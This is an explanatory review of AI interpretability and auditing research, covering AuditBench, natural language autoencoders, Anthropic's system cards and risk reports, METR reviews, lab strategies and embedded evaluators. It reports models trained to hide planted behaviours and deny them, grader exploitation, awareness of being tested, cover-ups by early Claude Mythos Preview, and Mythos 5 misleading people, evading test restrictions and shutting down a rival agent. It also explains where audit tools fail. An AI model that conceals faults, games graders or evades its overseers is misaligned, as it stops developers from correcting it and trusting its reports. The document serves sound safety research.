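Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. For example, one copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another offers only praise for Anthropic's researchers, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems.

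The 56 models cover fourteen behaviours, each combined with two ways of teaching it and two ways of preventing confessions. Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Because many of the models would admit to the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to. In the milder version, the models learned from confessions that another model had rewritten to reveal nothing. The stronger version also penalised the original confessions.

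The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the black-box tools let the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format, respectively. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool, runs them all and returns the results. A fourth tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tested the model in 106 scenarios.

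| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continue plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Write the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Choose the start of the reply, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% without an extra tool to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the agent's success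 rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and a steering vector made from confessions were the best of the five, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, had a similar weakness. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool makes a model continue plain text, so it is well suited to finding what the model learned from plain text. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

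The comparison may somewhat underrate white-box methods. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in particular situations, whereas the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for. The scores also don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model, because every model in the benchmark had a planted fault and the agent had ten guesses.

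### Why a tool that works alone may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. To benefit from a tool, an agent has to use it, recognise the useful part of the output and turn it into the right hypothesis. If it manages each step half the time, it succeeds in one run in eight, even if the tool's output always contains the answer.

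The agent often failed at the first step. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. These failures explain much of the benefit of scaffolding, which tries many different inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

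A tool can also draw the agent away from a method that works. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In half of these runs, it used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

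The last step can fail even when the evidence is good. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests.

The method can work well when the features suggest an obvious question. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. SAE features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, which raised the count to 8. The count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

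Anthropic similarly says that the outputs of its older interpretability tools, including SAEs, "don't speak for themselves". Oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce sentences, which an agent may find easier to use. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which was Anthropic's small model, might also make better use of the same tools.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, in some runs, search its training data or use an SAE or an NLA. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the paper describing the game. A run succeeded if the final report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

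Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the reply mentioned "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

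NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without an NLA, because they soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper. They did better than agents with all the data, which assumed that the fault came from post-training and mostly looked there. NLAs mainly helped explain the odd habits, and did not significantly increase the number that agents found.

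This NLA had several advantages that an auditor might not have with a new model. Earlier research on the same model had shown which layer contained the idea of reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA there. Text from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. The researchers also added a grading rule that let reports earn credit for evidence from inside the model. The rule was justified because the old grader undervalued such evidence, but it probably favours agents with an NLA. The researchers checked the new grader against their own judgements on 22 reports.

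The NLA's verbaliser started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had also been trained on the Oxford documents and might have mentioned reward-model bias because of that training, not because the activation encoded it. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. The source matters more if the auditor wants to claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. Giving the same verbaliser activations from a normal copy of Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

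These results don't contradict *AuditBench*, because the two tests measure different things:

| | *AuditBench* | NLA test |
|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | One version of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Success | One of ten guesses names the behaviour | The report explains the cause of the behaviour |
| White-box tools | SAEs, logit lens, oracles, steering | SAEs, NLAs |
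| Access to training data | No | In some runs |

The two studies don't show whether an NLA is better than a good black-box tool, because *AuditBench* did not include NLAs and the NLA test left out the scaffolded tools that did best in *AuditBench*. The faulty Haiku had also learned about its biases from invented documents, and *AuditBench* found white-box tools most useful on models trained that way. In both studies, SAEs added little.

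### Whether success on planted faults carries over

Developers want to find faults that ordinary training produces by accident, but researchers usually test their tools on faults they have planted with a short round of training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might be more spread out, and so harder to find.

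*AuditBench* shows that results on one kind of fault may be a poor guide to results on another. All four groups of models had the same 14 behaviours, yet the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest. If a change in the training method makes this much difference among planted faults, developers can't use these rates to estimate what share of accidental faults their tools will find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier model.

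Some accidental faults may be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers trained these models not to confess, whereas early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 openly answered English prompts in Russian. NLAs led Anthropic to faulty training data, which is good evidence that white-box tools can help with accidental faults. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 is another example, strengthened by retraining that confirmed the cause. But both investigations began with behaviour people had already noticed, so they don't show that the tools could find faults with no visible signs. Finding such faults is the main reason to use the tools in an audit.

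Published successes also can't provide a success rate, because nobody counts the accidental faults that an audit missed. Developers could get closer to one by recording every fault discovered after release and checking whether the earlier audit showed any sign of it. They could also plant faults less artificially, for example by leaving a few bad reward signals in a full round of post-training.

### How much a clean audit should reassure a developer

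Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden fault. If the audit finds a share d of such faults and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has a fault after a clean audit is

0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8).

The next table puts success rates from *AuditBench* into this formula.

| Audit | Faults found | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
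|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Ordinary chat, easiest models | 40.2% | 13.0% |
| Average white-box tool, easiest models | 46.9% | 11.7% |
| Scaffolded text completion, easiest models | 86.6% | 3.2% |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 16.3% |

In this example, the average white-box tool reduces the remaining chance of a fault by little more than one percentage point.

A real audit is much more thorough than one run by a small model. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated investigations. If runs missed faults independently, ten runs with a 22.2% success rate each would find 92% of faults (1 − 0.778¹⁰). But some faults are hard to find in every run. With ordinary chat, the *AuditBench* agent identified the models that showed strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely identified the ones that praised only Anthropic's researchers. Repeating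 an audit does little to uncover faults that the agent rarely finds, but a different tool might find them. White-box tools may therefore be worth using even if their average success rate is unimpressive, as long as they find faults that other tools miss.

A white-box tool can also mislead when it finds nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check 16 evaluations for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In seven of them, the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts even though the model never mentioned a test. But in the blackmail test, the NLA indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the model's statement didn't mention a test, so the tool can probably also miss awareness that the model doesn't state.

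As a control, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work and found awareness of being tested in two, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result slightly above 5% might be noise. They recommend comparing such figures between tests, not treating them as the share of cases in which the model believes it is being tested.

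### The case for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 combines behavioural tests, written reasoning and internal evidence. The company rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. It found no sign that the model pursued a dangerous goal across different situations.

The internal evidence weakened one part of this case. In about 0.1% of reinforcement learning episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Descriptions of its activations indicated awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and attempts to exploit that awareness in about 0.5%. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this. It also cautions that the 0.5% includes cases it considers harmless and is an average over post-training, so the rate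 in the finished model could differ.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 is poor at controlling its written reasoning, but this gives no reassurance about reasoning the model never writes down.

When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it became moderately more deceptive and more willing to cooperate with misuse. But one of the control vectors reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as the real vectors did. As with earlier models, the change could mean that some good behaviour depends on recognising tests, or only that steering disturbed the model. Either way, the result gives little support to a low estimate of risk.

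Relying so heavily on Claude models as judges is also a problem. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's principles. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals also conducted some of the audits. Anthropic acknowledges that these judgements may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. That check can detect favouritism, but not a mistake that both models make because they had similar training. White-box evidence has the same problem, since one Claude model writes an NLA's descriptions and another often interprets them. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, provided some independent evidence, but covered a smaller set of scenarios.

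### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue from all the available evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, the independent group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of them. The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in it Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and full drafts.

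METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have made it less sensitive. The calculation above has the same uncertainty. If an audit would probably have missed a fault, a clean result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

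In May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. That criticism concerned a danger other than misalignment, and Anthropic planned to revise the report.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. In a later review, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR can doubt the argument and still accept the conclusion because even a misaligned model may lack the ability or the opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

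Outsiders can't fully check these reviews. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data for a separate study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, and concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work". He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

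### Decisions that internal evidence has changed

Internal evidence has influenced training. Anthropic fixed some problems in Mythos Preview's training after SAE features drew attention to them, and NLAs helped it find the faulty data behind the language switching in Opus 4.6.

Cases in which internal evidence changed a release decision are harder to find. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* attributes this to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the same reason in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei writes that the company had models of this class in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Neither writer cites the internal signs of concealment in early versions of Mythos Preview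 as a reason.

Behaviour in tests also seems to have been the main reason for the higher risk rating in August. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions in its test environment. In an experiment where several agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent.

These accounts may understate the influence of internal evidence, because investigators try to confirm their findings with other methods. Once Anthropic had found the mismatched prompts and answers in Opus 4.6's training data, it no longer needed the NLA to justify a correction. A suspicion about a model's motives is harder to confirm this way, so a developer would have to decide whether to delay a release on the internal evidence alone. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying a release on that basis.

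## How laboratories organise this research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published most of the studies in which a developer interprets or steers its own models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved their interpretability teams from explaining whole networks to safety problems they can work on now. OpenAI uses interpretability in its alignment research but has also built small models that are easier to explain completely.

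### Anthropic

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks fully, by breaking a model into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts together produce behaviour. In the priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that this aim had changed substantially over the previous year.

The team's two main safety aims are now to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, partly because Anthropic wants to predict how its training will affect a model's alignment. This research describes models at several levels of detail. For example, researchers can study how the emotion vectors and the J-space affect behaviour without tracing every connection that produces them.

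The root-cause work includes the assessment of Claude's break-ins and a similar post on the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Lindsey adds that there is a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. Doing this accurately is hard. For example, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and concludes from the internal evidence that the model knew exactly what it was doing. But in other episodes with similar features active, Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

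Anthropic says in *Alignment* that a separate Alignment team develops the methods, environments and data for training Claude to be honest and harmless. The team also works on Claude's persona, tests the models and studies ways to oversee them. Many interpretability findings are useful only if the people who work on training act on them. Interpretability's link to release is more visible than its link to training, because Anthropic's system cards report evidence from inside the models alongside the behavioural tests.

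On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but Mathur doesn't mention interpretability. Some of these people may work on white-box monitoring, but the announcement isn't evidence that the interpretability team is growing.

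Anthropic is also assessing how significant algorithmic advances affect safety and monitorability before it uses them in training, a change that might matter more to that team. If a new design let a model do much more of its reasoning without writing it down, the company would ideally find out before it trained a frontier model with that design.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues describe moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence. They look for problems where people with interpretability skills have a comparative advantage over other researchers. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is a good candidate, since a prompt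 that tells the model to forget about the test also mentions the test.

Researchers measure progress with proxy tasks. Nobody can yet measure whether a technique would expose a hidden goal in a future model, but researchers can plant a goal in a current model and see whether the technique finds it. Another proxy task is stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Proxy tasks can show researchers that an appealing idea doesn't work, but they can also mislead them if they differ from the real problem in some important way, as the uneven results of *AuditBench* suggest.

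Researchers on a focused project start with a proxy task and look for a method that solves it, while those on an exploratory project start with curiosity. The team advises exploratory researchers to begin in a setting that is likely to be useful, set a time limit, and then test what they have learned on a proxy task. For both kinds of project, the team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only after these have failed.

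To find out why a model deleted a user's files, a researcher following this advice would read the model's reasoning and rerun the episode with different prompts before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Anthropic used methods like these to explain the Claude Opus 4.7 break-in, without reading any activations.

Nanda begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, with case studies that influenced his thinking. The team's own disappointing results with SAEs also favour the pivot.

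Google has applied the strategy to its products. János Kramár and Josh Engels, two of the eight people who wrote the post, also led the paper on the misuse probes for Gemini. But the team still builds tools for more ambitious work, such as Gemma Scope 2, which it released in the same month as the new strategy.

### OpenAI's two lines of research

OpenAI's interpretability researchers have worked closely with its alignment researchers on faults that training introduces. This work identified the toxic persona feature and produced the attribution method for finding which features drive a misaligned answer. In both cases the researchers knew what the fault was and used the model's internals to explain it.

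Training sparse models is a longer-term project. An SAE gives researchers a sparse description of a model that is already trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead made the model itself sparse. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron ended up with only a few connections.

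If each neuron in an ordinary model has 2,000 incoming connections, tracing one neuron's input back through three layers involves 2,000³, or 8 billion, possible paths. With five connections per neuron, there are 125.

The researchers gave the models simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model had to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, replacing the removed parts' activations with their averages. What was left for the quotation task was small enough to read:

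1. An early layer detects that a token is a quotation mark and records which kind it is.
2. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Researchers can follow the whole computation in such a small circuit and check that it does the task alone, which brings them much closer to complete understanding than a list of features does. But the explanation covers only one simple task.

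The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. They have early results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that they can use the sparse model to help explain the ordinary one. If this works at scale, OpenAI could keep its efficient models and use sparse ones to study them.

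In its published account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI relies on behaviour. To study evaluation awareness, it compared how models act in tests and in production, whereas Anthropic suppressed that awareness inside the model. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected.

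### The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI has also looked outside the company for interpretability expertise. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

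OpenAI and Goodfire reportedly discussed an acquisition for more than $5 billion or some other commercial partnership. That price would be over four times Goodfire's February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion (IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same reporting). The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long term if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. These details come from unnamed sources, but OpenAI and Goodfire have confirmed the narrower agreement they signed in November.

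Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire who argues that neurons are mostly clean, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. So Altman may have wanted a better way to read networks in general, as well as help with the summer's incidents.

### The programmes compared

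| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Monitor unverbalised misalignment and find root causes, with some basic science | Solve practical safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks | Explain and correct misalignment; build models that are easier to interpret |
| Links to training and release | Audits and incident investigations; evidence in system cards | Members of the team developed probes for Gemini | Joint work with alignment researchers; Goodfire to analyse training runs |
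| Published tools and methods | Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the J-lens, emotion vectors | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Latent attribution, weight-sparse models |
| Reported use on its own models | Claude: training, audits, incidents and misuse monitoring | Gemini: misuse monitoring. Gemma: research | GPT-4o: research on emergent misalignment |

The last row shows only what the companies have reported. Anthropic publishes unusually long system cards, so it may look further ahead of the others than it is.

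Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers appear less often in this literature. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao and colleagues at Meta used transcoders to study how Llama 3.1 8B reasons. They trained a classifier to recognise incorrect reasoning steps from the features involved and the connections between them.

Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, have also released the weights of some of their models, so outsiders can do this work for them. Anthropic's researchers used Llama for *AuditBench*, and Goodfire used Qwen to study neurons. A company that publishes little about interpretability may still do a lot of it. It may want to keep its methods from competitors or may not think the results are worth writing up. xAI's short list of publications is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do with Grok's activations.

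### What outside firms can examine

Outside evaluators usually get to see more text than ordinary users do, but they don't get access to activations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought that ordinary users don't see. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and decided which parts of that information METR could publish.

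External evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has tested it. Some risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months, are meant to address both problems.

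OpenAI announced four such arrangements on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company presents them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that it and other developers signed in September. Mowshowitz quotes the terms:

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems |
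| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, evaluations and results, safety documents |

Only Goodfire's task is described as analysing internals. Access to a checkpoint can mean permission to read its activations or only to send it prompts. METR's terms mention sampling from checkpoints (having them generate text).

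Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because the promise of "deep access" doesn't specify what that includes. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) The public may therefore learn the least from Goodfire, which has the closest view of the models' internals.

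The other arrangements are short and narrow in scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question bears directly on unverbalised reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

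Critics compare these terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that few can talk freely with staff. Employees often know where the blind spots are. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

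Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's limits and redactions affected its conclusions. If Apollo reports finding no subversion, readers will at least be able to judge how thoroughly it could investigate.

Anthropic has offered METR broader access, including office space, internal tools and systems. But according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, staff cannot share some categories of information with METR, including model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This restriction matters for white-box work because an evaluator has to know something about a model's layers to choose which activations to read and to interpret them. METR could still ask Anthropic to run a probe or an NLA, but it would have to rely on Anthropic to apply the tool properly.

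A dispute at OpenAI also concerns model architecture. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after it suspected them of leaking information about its models' designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. The three had warned colleagues that possible new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Outsiders can't check that warning if they aren't allowed to know the designs.

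### Near-term usefulness or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim for tools that help now or for a complete explanation of a model. Those who favour useful tools now expect partial understanding to be enough for many jobs, such as catching known kinds of misuse. Those who want a complete explanation worry that the unexplained parts of a model could contain a hidden goal.

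Nanda once hoped for complete understanding but now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. He told Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports his view. Astral Codex Ten recounts that methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones in 2024 and 2025, and that teams that mapped the same model reported different features. Attempts to use the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

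These failures count more against SAEs than against the goal of complete understanding. OpenAI researchers have explained some computations from beginning to end, at least in small sparse models designed for the purpose. Cammarata's neuron audit suggests that ordinary networks may also be tidier than people thought. Neither result is close to a guarantee, because the sparse models need too much compute to replace frontier models and Cammarata's audit leaves some neurons unexplained.

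Another objection concerns how the pragmatic approach selects research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that white-box methods must compete with black-box methods that don't have the same overhead. It argues that the methods that survive will be those that score well on a proxy task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with their theories, and that a rule requiring every project to produce benefits within ten years would have served them badly.

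The pragmatic strategy leaves some room for this by allowing curiosity-driven projects. But those projects have a time limit and are eventually tested on a proxy task too, so a slow line of research could still be dropped. Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen because they succeeded. Plenty of scientists have followed their curiosity for decades without finding anything as important, and a proxy task is one way to notice this sooner.

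*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses NLAs as an example of a method that fails by both standards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser can describe thoughts the model never had. Both criticisms are fair, but an NLA can still generate leads that researchers check in other ways, as they did with the faulty training data for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months makes sense if models are already causing incidents and putting less of their reasoning into words. A complete theory ten years from now might come too late for the models where it would have mattered most. But if developers will eventually need proof that a model has no hidden goal, a series of useful short-term tools may never provide it.

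The field can pursue more than one approach. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, while Wiblin puts the number for all of mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. The two counts use different definitions, but they suggest that pragmatic work was still a minority in 2025. Pragmatic work also uses methods from the older programme. Anthropic developed SAEs as a step towards explaining whole networks, then used their features to search Mythos Preview's training run for misbehaviour.
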